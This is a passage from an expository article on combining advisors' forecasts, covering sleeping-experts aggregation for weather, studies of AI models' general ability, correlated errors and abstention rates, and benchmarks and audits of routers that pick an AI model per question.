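Most of the improvement came from ordinary aggregation, which reduced the plain average's error by 12%. Sleeping reduced it by about another 2%. The best single advisor did worse than either method, even though the researchers picked it in hindsight for each station and forecast length. A combination can beat all its members because its squared error equals the weighted average of their squared errors minus the weighted variance of their forecasts. If two equally weighted forecasts are 8°C and 12°C and the temperature turns out to be 10.5°C, their squared errors average 4.25 and their variance is 4, so the combined forecast of 10°C has a squared error of 0.25.

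In Part I, ordinary exponential weighting had an error of 1.27°C, while two second-order methods by Gaillard and colleagues, which have better theoretical bounds, had errors of 1.31°C and 1.38°C.

The sleeping method had a significantly lower root mean square error than ordinary aggregation for 36% of the combinations of station and forecast length, and it was never significantly worse. Compared with the best fixed mixture, it was significantly better in 31% of cases and significantly worse in 23%. It helped more in some difficult conditions. For example, when the temperature was within a degree of freezing in November and December, and forecasters had to decide between rain and snow, it cut the error from 1.45°C to 1.29°C. At four stations in the south of France, it tended to make large errors slightly worse.

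The improvement came from making better use of the biased advisors. Under ordinary aggregation, their weights soon fell close to zero and stayed there. With sleeping, their weights were much larger when they were awake, while the weights of the other seven advisors changed little. The shifts were abrupt and followed the weather from day to day.

For about ten days in December 2021, every advisor except the two cold ones forecast temperatures that were far too high for Chamonix, in the Alps. Ordinary aggregation kept relying mainly on the corrected forecast that had done best until then. The sleeping method activated the cold advisors, gave them large weights, and made smaller errors on almost every day. Over the whole period, its error for 48-hour forecasts in Chamonix was 1.54°C, compared with 1.68°C for ordinary aggregation.

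Fixed Share did best on electricity but did worse than ordinary aggregation on temperature. Pfitzner and colleagues think this is because Fixed Share suits lasting changes in which forecast is best, while a biased weather forecast is typically the best one for only a few days.

The program that wakes the advisors considerably affects the results, as the choice of boundaries between domains does. It was not very accurate, scoring 0.23 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The learner limits the damage by reducing the weights of advisors that do badly when awake. The error would have been 1.08°C with a perfect wake-up program, and 0.89°C with the actual program and specialists that never erred when awake. Better specialists might therefore help more than better timing, although no real forecast is perfect.

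Advisors may also be silent for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a failed data feed. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) tests this case on data from 2025, using models built on forecasts from several weather services. It finds that combining sources beats any individual model unless 75% or more of the forecasts are missing.

### What a replay leaves out

Weather and electricity demand suit replays because forecasts have little effect on them. The data also contain real changes, such as cold spells and holidays, that artificial tests might miss. But researchers can make a method look better by choosing its settings in hindsight. With the best fixed settings, the French electricity error would have been 0.598, compared with 0.623 when the learner tuned itself. Pfitzner and colleagues avoided tuning on their test data, but they used data from after the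 test period, which a forecaster in 2020 would not have had.

In a replay, the recorded forecasts stay the same whatever weights the algorithm assigns, so the test cannot show how advisors would behave if they knew they were being weighted. A human advisor whose income or influence depended on the weights might abstain on hard questions, copy the leader, or exaggerate to stand out. The Slovak data show that not forecasting at difficult times can improve an advisor's record even when nobody planned it.

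Replays are also less reliable when the outcome depends on the decision. Mitchell's calendar program showed its suggestions as default values, and he may have accepted some he would not otherwise have chosen. If so, the recorded choices favored the old program, and Blum's figures understate the specialists' advantage.

In medicine, the problem is more serious, because a hospital's records show only the result of the treatment each patient received. Scoring an advisor only on patients who received the treatment it recommended could be misleading, because those patients may have been healthier to begin with. If the hospital had sometimes chosen treatments at random and recorded the probabilities, researchers could correct for this as bandit algorithms do. Without such records, they would need to make assumptions about how doctors chose treatments, or run a new experiment.

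## Measurements of AI competence, shared errors and abstention

Weighting improved the weather and electricity forecasts because the advisors' errors partly offset one another and some advisors did best in particular conditions. The same may not be true of AI models. The leading ones are general-purpose products that learned from similar text, so a model that is better at medicine may be better at law too. Different models may also make the same mistakes, or answer when they should abstain. Researchers have measured all three on large numbers of models.

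### One general ability

Factor analysis is the usual way to find out how many separate abilities underlie a set of scores. The scores are arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. If the models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, a single hidden number per model, called a general factor, can account for most of the variation in the scores. A benchmark's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variance in those scores that the factor explains.

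Principal component analysis, a close relative, looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If every pair among b benchmarks has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, the first component's share of the total variance is

(1 + (b − 1) × r) / b

This share is 90% for five benchmarks with correlations of 0.875. It would still be 20% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, so a high share means less when there are few benchmarks.

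The early results conflicted. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. The factors were not independent. Across the 29 models, comprehension correlated with language modeling at 0.43 and with reasoning at 0.51, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this work.

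Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests, with an average loading of 0.81. One factor alone did not fit their data well, so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) also found that a very small number of dimensions describe most benchmark scores. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, found only weak specialization among 26 recent models.

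In newer studies, the share of variance explained is even higher. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explains 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in humans.

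The 90% depends on which benchmarks go into the table. The same paper reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge that is not among the five benchmarks behind the 90%. Conversely, a table full of similar tests will show one strong factor whatever the models are like. According to the 156-model study, many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

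There is less evidence about languages. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) finds that one component explains 75% of the variance across eight tests in Danish. This suggests that a model good at one task in Danish is usually good at others. It doesn't show whether the best model in Danish is also the best in English, which a learner would need to know before treating languages as separate domains.

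### Ability minus difficulty

The Rasch model, which the Danish statistician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for school tests, expresses the idea of a single ability as a formula. Each advisor has one ability and each question has one difficulty, and

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When an advisor's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. Suppose one advisor has an ability of 2 and another an ability of 1. On a question of difficulty 1.5, the first is right 62% of the time and the second 38%. On an easy question of difficulty −2, they are right 98% and 95% of the time. The gap depends on the difficulty, but the abler advisor is more likely to be right on every question. If the Rasch model were exactly true, a global ranking would be enough to pick the better advisor, and separate records for each domain would only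 slow the learner down.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a similar formula to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each AI model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope that determines how quickly scores rise with capability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variance.

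Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies aim for different strengths. They also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found a second component he called "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with poor vision and mathematics.

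These studies exaggerate how well ability generalizes across domains among the advisors a learner would actually consult, because they compare weak models with strong ones, whose large differences in overall ability outweigh any domain-specific differences. Suppose overall ability has a standard deviation of 1 across all models, and each model's performance in a domain deviates from its overall ability with a standard deviation of one third. Overall ability then explains 90% of the variance within a domain. Among a group of leading models whose overall abilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, it explains only 26% if the domain deviations stay the same.

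In Ho and colleagues' data, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of capability of one another, a difference of at most five percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 1. With gaps that small, modest strengths in one domain can change which model comes first.

The clearest sign that different models lead in different domains comes from a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in six domains, and found that the domain leaders came from three companies. If the domains were equally large and the leaders didn't change, an algorithm that followed each domain's leader would give an effective number of companies between 2 and 3. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, still recommends choosing models for knowledge tasks by their intended use instead of their general performance.

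The differences are real but small compared with the gap between a current model and a two-year-old one. A learner choosing among current models can gain from keeping separate records, but it needs many questions to detect leads of a few percentage points, and new models may arrive before it has seen enough.

### A diagnostic system and doctors

Differences between people and AI systems are much larger. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who work on the case together. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system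 asks questions, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the AI system, MAI-DxO, was right on 83% of complex cases. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Its lead fell from 47 percentage points over physicians with references on the complex cases to 33 points on the emergency cases.

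The Rasch model predicts a fixed gap between the AI system and physicians in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The lead in percentage points can therefore vary, so a smaller lead on ordinary cases would not by itself show that physicians have a relative strength there. If the gap from the complex cases held, physicians should score about 32% on cases that the AI system gets right 80% of the time. They scored 47% on the ordinary cases. The AI system also did slightly worse on the ordinary cases than on the complex ones, while physicians did better, so which set was harder depended on who was answering. The comparison is rough because it treats all cases within a set as equally difficult, and the physicians may not have worked under the same conditions on both sets.

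Even if physicians are relatively better at ordinary cases, separate records would give them little influence. With η = 0.2 and these error rates, a physician's weight after 100 emergency cases would be about 0.1% of the AI system's. In this test, the AI system is like advisor D, which led in both medicine and law.

However, the study compared the AI system with individual generalists and did not include teams of specialists, the advisors that domain-specific trust is meant to identify. A cardiologist might do far better than 47% on heart cases and abstain on the rest. The cases were also simulated, and the scores don't measure whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

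### The same wrong answers

If two advisors are wrong on different questions, a vote or a good choice between them can avoid many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how far this holds for AI models by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
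|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some pairs of models almost always gave the same answer when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of such questions, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised this agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two models of average accuracy, by about 13 points on HELM and about five on Hugging Face.

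This is a problem for a learner, because the accurate models that get the most weight also add the least to one another. Part of the effect may come from the questions, since accurate models get the easy ones right and their remaining errors are on questions with tempting wrong answers or incorrect official answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. If each model had independently erred on 60% of the questions, all 37 would have failed together on about six questions in a billion. On one of the 160 questions, all the models chose the same one of nine wrong answers, which may mean that the answer key was wrong and the models were right.

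Choosing advisors from different companies is an obvious remedy, but it helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

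The first term is the expected value if the errors were independent. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Both would accept 4% of them if their errors were independent, 8.2% if the correlation were 0.26, and 9.8% if it were 0.36. Instead of lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, the learner could get the same improvement by finding two models that each accept about 17% of false claims, with the correlation still at 0.36.

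Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on five datasets, using both the models' written answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a learner does better to measure particular pairs than to rely on company names. Shared errors can severely weaken a judging panel. Kohli found that nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes.

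### Answering without knowing

Specialist algorithms work best when advisors abstain on the questions they would get wrong. AA-Omniscience measures whether models do this by letting them decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reports each model's accuracy over all the questions and its "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

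Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the test, reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. A year later, the leading models varied widely in how often they guessed on questions they could not answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

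The table shows what these rates would mean for four advisors who each know the answers to exactly half of the questions.

| Guessing rate | Questions answered (of 100) | Wrong answers | Error rate when awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 52 | 2 | 4% |
| 11% | 55.5 | 5.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 75 | 25 | 33% |
| 59% | 79.5 | 29.5 | 37% |

All four have the same knowledge, but an answer from the first is far more reliable. A model with a low guessing rate may also know little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but was a poor judge of when to abstain. Its net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 43. This implies that it gave wrong answers to 24% of all the questions, or nearly three quarters of those it could not answer correctly.

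Other research suggests that training can make this worse. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no answer or left out necessary information. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are now old, but the spread in the 2026 figures shows that the problem persists. Google's models guessed much less than the others, which shows that developers can largely avoid the problem.

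### Experts outside their field

Human experts also give advice when they should abstain. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses people who are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne argues that trespassers should usually be much less confident than they are. He says they are often overconfident because people without a field's skills may be unable to recognize mistakes in it, and because many important questions belong to several fields at once, so almost anyone who answers them is trespassing.

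Experiments support the worry that people misjudge their own knowledge. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning reported in 2015 that people who rated their knowledge of personal finance highly were more likely to claim familiarity with made-up financial terms. They overclaimed within the field they thought they knew, so telling them to stay in that field would not have stopped them.

Professional boundaries don't always match differences in skill. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists were hardly better at forecasting events in their own region or subject than experts from other fields. A learner that woke only the credentialed specialists would have gained little and lost useful advisors. Pauling's case calls for the opposite treatment, so it is safer to let experts answer and keep a separate record for each domain, provided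 that the outcomes eventually become known.

No study has given human experts and AI models the same test of abstention across many fields, so it isn't clear which group more often answers questions outside its competence.

### What the learner can correct

Weighting advisors by domain can correct for differences in skill. An advisor like Pauling would keep a high weight in chemistry and lose it in medicine after enough errors there. The algorithm can make this change without information about why the advice was bad, but it requires outcomes. Until they arrive, an advisor working outside their field keeps the starting weight.

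Guessing is harder to correct because a guesser's poor record limits its influence only while better advisors are awake. When all the others abstain, the guesser decides the answer, whatever its weight. Suppose the advisors in the table above with guessing rates of 4% and 59% know the answers to the same 50 questions, and the first guesses only on questions where the second also guesses. The second is then the only one awake on about 27 questions, and it gets all of them wrong.

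The learner can fix this if it is allowed to say "I don't know". It can treat "only one advisor is awake" as a context and add an advisor that always recommends declining, with a loss of, say, 0.4 for declining and 1 for an error. In that context, the guesser loses 0.6 more per question than the advisor that declines. With η = 0.2 and equal starting weights, the guesser's share falls to about 8% after 20 such questions, so the learner comes to use the other advisors' silence as evidence that it should decline.

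Shared errors are the most serious limitation. A learner can avoid counting similar models as independent votes by grouping them into blocs or by judging each one on what it adds to the combined answer. But no set of weights can produce an answer that no advisor gave. If all the advisors are wrong on the same 5% of questions, the learner is also wrong on at least 5%, unless it declines to answer some of them. Its regret on those questions is zero, so low regret would not reveal these errors.

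Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions alone showed that at least 11% were false. The check misses cases where both models confidently reject the true statement and accept the false one. A trained detector can find some of these. On familiar kinds of claims, it ranked a shared error above a correct agreement about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but on new datasets this fell to between 64% and 66%.

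The problem gets worse if the learner uses another AI model to decide which answers were right. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. The judges also underrate more accurate models. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20 questions out of 100. An advisor that always gives the judge's answer is right 80 times but gets credit for all 100. Another advisor is right 90 times, including on 15 of the questions the judge gets wrong, but gets credit for at most 80. The learner will give nearly all the weight to the worse advisor, and more data from the same judge will only reinforce the mistake. To correct it, the learner needs outcomes from another source, such as laboratory results or human experts who check a random sample of the answers.

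## Tests of routers that choose an AI model for each question

A router is a program that reads a question and chooses which of several AI models will answer it. Companies use routers mainly to save money, since a cheap model can answer many questions as well as an expensive one. But a router can also send medical questions to one model and legal questions to another, much as a specialist algorithm would. Tests of routers therefore show how well real AI models can be matched to the questions they are good at.

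### How routers learn

Developers train most routers once, on stored answers. They put the same questions to every model in the pool, grade the answers and record what each one cost. Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) published more than 405,000 such results in *RouterBench* so that other researchers could compare routers without paying for new answers.

A small language model called an encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, and similar questions get similar lists. The router uses this list to score each model, usually by estimating its chance of answering correctly. The simplest method, nearest neighbors, finds perhaps 50 stored questions that resemble the new one and scores each model by its success on them. Other methods fit a formula for each model's success (regression), learn which of two models does better (pairwise ranking), or predict which model to choose (classification).

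Routers commonly take cost into account in one of two ways. They can exclude every model whose expected cost exceeds a budget and pick the highest score among the rest, or they can subtract a penalty for cost from each score and pick the highest result. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of being right and costs 2 cents, while another has an 85% chance and costs 0.1 cents. With a penalty of 0.05 for each cent spent, their scores are 0.80 and 0.845, so the router picks the cheaper model.

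A specialist algorithm updates its weights after every outcome, and its regret guarantee holds whatever questions arrive. A router trained once has no such guarantee, and its scores go out of date when the models or the questions change. But it can find groups of similar questions by itself, so nobody has to list the contexts beforehand. A few routers do keep learning, such as OrcaRouter, which uses a bandit algorithm called LinUCB. LinUCB estimates each model's success from the features of the question and adds a bonus for models it has rarely tried.

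### A hidden global ranking

Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, examined how routers' choices change as their budget grows. RouterBench has 11 models from the GPT-4 period, of which GPT-4 is both the strongest and the most expensive. With larger budgets, the routers chose GPT-4 more often, and several eventually sent it almost every question. An ideal chooser, which knows all the results in advance and picks the cheapest of the best-performing models for each question, needed GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the questions.

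No real router could match the ideal chooser, partly because the ideal chooser benefits from other models' lucky guesses. If ten cheap models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, and the ideal chooser would always pick a correct one. The 20% figure therefore understates how often a sensible person would want GPT-4. Even so, the routers also overused GPT-4 on the questions they had trained on, so unfamiliar questions were not the main cause.

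To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score of a model on a question = the model's average score + a question-specific part

They then took cases where a costly model and a cheaper one did equally well, and measured how often the costly one had the higher score. Without any systematic preference, this would happen about half the time.

| Type of router | Full score | Average only | Question-specific part only |
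|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Nearest neighbors | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise ranking | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Classification | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

In the first three types, the preference for costly models comes almost entirely from the averages. Suppose a costly model's average score is 0.80 and a cheap model's is 0.65. The question-specific parts have to favor the cheap model by more than 0.15 before the router chooses it, which they rarely do. The averages therefore put the models in nearly the same order for every question, even though the router appears to judge each one separately.

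A controlled experiment supports this explanation. When Lai and colleagues added only random noise to the scores, the costly model came out ahead about 50% of the time. Adding a small bonus for models that were stronger overall raised this to 68–79% on four benchmarks, and assigning the same bonuses to models at random brought it back to about 50%.

The averages have so much influence because it is often hard to predict from the question which model will succeed. When a regression router has little else to go on, its predictions stay close to each model's overall record. A nearest-neighbor router's predictions do the same when it uses many neighbors, because a large neighborhood resembles the whole set of questions. Relying on the averages is reasonable when evidence is thin, and the routers often made more errors when the researchers removed them. The waste arises when two models are equally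 likely to be right and the router picks the more expensive one.

Lai and colleagues built a router called EquiRouter to avoid this. It learns to rank the better of two models higher, or the cheaper one if they did equally well. On RouterBench it matched GPT-4's accuracy at 89% of GPT-4's cost, while most of the other routers could not match that accuracy at any budget. Removing the rule about cheaper models raised the cost only slightly. With more training questions, two older routers matched GPT-4 more cheaply than EquiRouter did. An 11% saving is also modest if other models could really have handled 80% of the questions.

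### Routers that choose the cheapest model

The classification routers in the table have only a weak preference for costly models. Their scores depend on which model the training data labels as the right choice, so they can also learn to choose cheap models too often. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained classifiers to predict which of four Gemma 4 models was the cheapest that could answer a question fully. The smallest model was the right choice for 79% of the questions, and standard classifiers learned to choose it every time. They did the same when trained on random features or shuffled labels, so the text of the questions had no effect on their choices.

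Perfect routing on those questions would have given an effective number of models of about 1.6, because the smallest model was so often good enough. The classifiers' routing gave 1. So routers can send most questions to the strongest model or to the cheapest one, depending on whether training rewards a high chance of success or choosing the cheapest model that is good enough.

The labels were also unreliable, because they came from an AI judge. On a test of general knowledge, the judge gave the largest model full marks on 58% of questions, but the answer key showed that the model was right on 82% of those where its choice could be read. The judge understated the benefit of moving from the smallest model to the largest, at 16 percentage points instead of 29. On medical questions, it overstated the benefit, at 51 points instead of 40. A router trained on these scores would use the large model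 too little for general knowledge and too much for medical questions.

### Twenty-one methods with similar results

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little difference in accuracy among the best learning methods for routers. It compared 21 methods on five benchmarks, using six encoders. The five best methods on each benchmark differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, and nearest neighbors was among the leaders on every benchmark. Even the best routers were between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points less accurate than an ideal chooser.

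Lucky guesses explain only a little of this gap. On one benchmark, Lu and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and gave it credit only if most of its answers were right. The ideal chooser's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained. This check removes luck that varies between attempts, but a model that consistently picks the right option for a bad reason would still pass.

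Questions that few models can answer make up 9% to 43% of each benchmark but account for 53% to 81% of the gap. Across these questions, the correct answers come from many different models, yet the routers chose almost the same mix of models as on all the others, picking the strongest overall model far more often than any other. They rarely detected when a usually weaker model was the one to trust.

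Lu and colleagues then increased the number of training questions from about 23,000 to 302,000, used a larger encoder and trained it specifically for routing. Together these changes improved eight routers by an average of 1.24 percentage points, leaving them 13.3 points below the ideal. With the extra data and larger encoder, but without training the encoder for routing, nearest neighbors reached the same average accuracy as the eight. The researchers suggest that a router may need to see part of each model's answer before choosing. This would cost more, since several models would have to start answering every question.

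Two leading routers could choose different models on as many as 70% of the questions, yet their accuracy typically differed by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because the questions that only one of them got right were split about evenly between the two. Routers with nearly the same accuracy can therefore distribute work among the models very differently, which matters especially for the concentration of influence.

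### Domains capture most of what routers learn

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, also found that the leading routers perform alike. These routers did about as well as a simple table that assigns each dataset to the model that did best on it. This suggests that the routers mostly learn which model is good at mathematics, which is good at programming, and so on.

This is encouraging for trust by domain. The table is easy to understand and audit, and a specialist algorithm could learn it from outcomes if someone supplied the domains. The comparison slightly overstates how well the table would do in practice, because the researchers chose each dataset's best model in hindsight, and a real learner would make some mistakes while learning which model was best.

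The same study has some of the best evidence that different models do best in different domains. Among 20 small models of similar size, Intern-S1-mini and Qwen3-8B often led in mathematics, Qwen-Coder and Fin-R1 in programming, and other models in logic and recognizing emotions. Fin-R1 is a model for financial reasoning, so its success in programming shows that a model's label doesn't reliably predict where it will do well.

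Li and colleagues also tested 13 larger models that differed widely in price and ability. GPT-5 was the most accurate on average. The best routing improved on its accuracy by up to 4%, or matched it at 31.7% lower cost. One router, Avengers-Pro, achieved nearly all the best combinations of price and accuracy. It sorts questions into clusters and uses each model's record in the relevant cluster, which is close to trusting models by domain, with the domain boundaries drawn automatically. Several of the same researchers had developed Avengers-Pro. In the main RouterBench test by Lai and colleagues, Avengers-Pro never matched GPT-4.

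### An audit of commercial routers

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported much less favorable results for six off-the-shelf routers. They tested the routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, divided equally among eight categories such as programming, mathematics and office work. For each question, they recorded which model the router chose, then generated and graded that model's answer themselves.

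The researchers compared each setting with a random choice between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Opus was the most accurate of 26 models, and Flash was 1.6 percentage points less accurate but 96% cheaper. The researchers could match any router's cost by adjusting how often they chose Opus. None of the 14 settings did better than this random mix, and 13 did significantly worse. The table shows the most accurate setting for each router and its difference from the random mix in percentage points.

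| Router | Models available | Models used | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Difference from random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | up to 415 | 10 | $57 | 79.8% | −2.0 |
| Azure | 21 | 10 | $52 | 79.3% | −2.2 |
| Not Diamond | 132 | 5 | $27 | 77.2% | −4.1 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 26 | 6 | $69 | 80.9% | −1.0 (within the margin of error) |
| Nadir | 2 | 2 | $120 | 81.1% | −1.4 |
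| OrcaRouter | 187 | 96 | $29 | 71.0% | −10.5 |

A random mix costing only $10 per thousand questions was right 81.2% of the time, at least as often as any of the routers.

The researchers work for a company, Fastino Labs, and may have a commercial interest in the results, but they reported that their own router also did no better than random choice. A stronger objection is that they chose the pair after seeing how all 26 models performed, and that Flash had been available for less than two weeks when they ran the routers. They therefore repeated the comparison using an older pair for routers that did not yet offer Flash. Five settings were then statistically indistinguishable from random choice, and the other nine were still worse.

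OrcaRouter is the only one of the six routers that Wang and colleagues describe as learning from live traffic, and it had the worst result. This is weak evidence against online learning, because the researchers gave OrcaRouter only 1,000 warm-up questions for 187 models. That is about five per model, too few for any bandit algorithm to compare them reliably. A test with a shorter list of good models would have been fairer.

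Price can also affect which model answers, for reasons mostly unrelated to competence. In the Rasch model, a strong model and a weak one differ little in accuracy on very easy questions, and also on very hard ones, where both usually fail. A router designed to get the most accuracy for the money should therefore send the hardest questions to the cheap model. It should also use the expensive model where answers are short, since short answers cost less. Five of the settings tended to send questions with longer expected answers to cheaper models, even though such questions were usually harder.

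### How much specialization is left to use

Wang and colleagues argue that a router seldom needs more than two models. They imagined a router that knows how difficult each question is and sends harder questions to stronger models. At every budget, the best pair of models came within one percentage point of the best larger set. Models of intermediate price therefore added little in this test. But the test sorts questions only by difficulty, which leaves out specialization, so a model unusually good at law could still be useful.

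In a separate, direct test of specialization, the researchers started from the Rasch model, added up to eight features for each question, and let every model be better or worse at questions with each feature. The log loss fell from 0.27 to 0.24, which means the typical probability given to the actual result rose from about 76% to 79%. The test was generous because the researchers partly inferred a question's features from how the other models had done on it, which a real router could not know beforehand.

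A small average improvement may still include large gains on some questions or in some pools of models. On SPROUT, an older benchmark with 13 models, Wang and colleagues found that choosing a model by the source of the question worked better than choosing by difficulty. They also accept that specialization can matter among frontier models, and cite a technical report on Sakana Fugu, a system that chooses between models by predicting which will succeed. They did not audit Sakana Fugu, which might have made good use of specialization, because it does not reveal which model it has chosen.

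The two studies' results probably differ largely because their pools of models differ. When a cheap model is within 1.6 points of the best one, as in Wang and colleagues' pool, even excellent routing can add little. Li and colleagues tested small models of similar size with more distinct strengths, so choosing by domain could help more.

Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, propose measuring how much models differ before building a router. They represent each model by its scores on a set of test questions and compare these records, ignoring differences in overall accuracy as far as possible. If two models each answer 80 questions correctly and 70 of these are the same, the distance between them is 1 − 70/80, or 0.125. Two models that never succeed on the same question have a distance of 1. For larger pools, the researchers group the models at every possible distance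 and combine the results into one measure of diversity. This measure is zero if all the models have the same record, in which case it makes no difference which one the router chooses.

By this measure, pools of purpose-built specialists were much more diverse than equally large pools of real models. Fewer than ten of the 112 models in the EmbedLLM benchmark captured most of its diversity, and four were enough for RouterBench. A company could therefore get most of the benefit of a large pool from a few models, provided they differ from one another.

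Besides diversity, a router needs stability, meaning that it should send the same question to the same model when someone words it differently. Huot and colleagues tested this by adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms, rearranging sentences, paraphrasing whole questions and adding irrelevant details. Nearest-neighbor routers were most accurate with specialist models, but their choices were also least stable there. Routers that asked a language model to choose were stable throughout. If a typing error can move a medical question to a model meant for law, the developer cannot rely on the medical model to handle medical questions, even if average accuracy is high.

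### Does routing spread use over more models?

The vLLM router comes closest to a direct test of trust by domain. It assigns each question to one of the eight categories and uses the model with the best record in that category. It used six models, so if it sorted the questions correctly, its effective number of models was between 4.6 and 5.3, while the random mix's can never exceed 2. Choosing by category therefore spread the questions over more models, but its accuracy did not differ detectably from that of a random mix of the same cost.

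Some of this spread was probably due to luck. The router chose among 26 models using 116 to 464 graded questions per category. With 300 questions, a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, more than the gap between Opus and Flash, so chance could easily have decided which model led a category. Spreading use was also expensive, since the router cost about seven times as much as the $10 mix for roughly the same accuracy. But price played no part in its choices, and a version that broke near-ties in favor of cheaper models might have cost much less.

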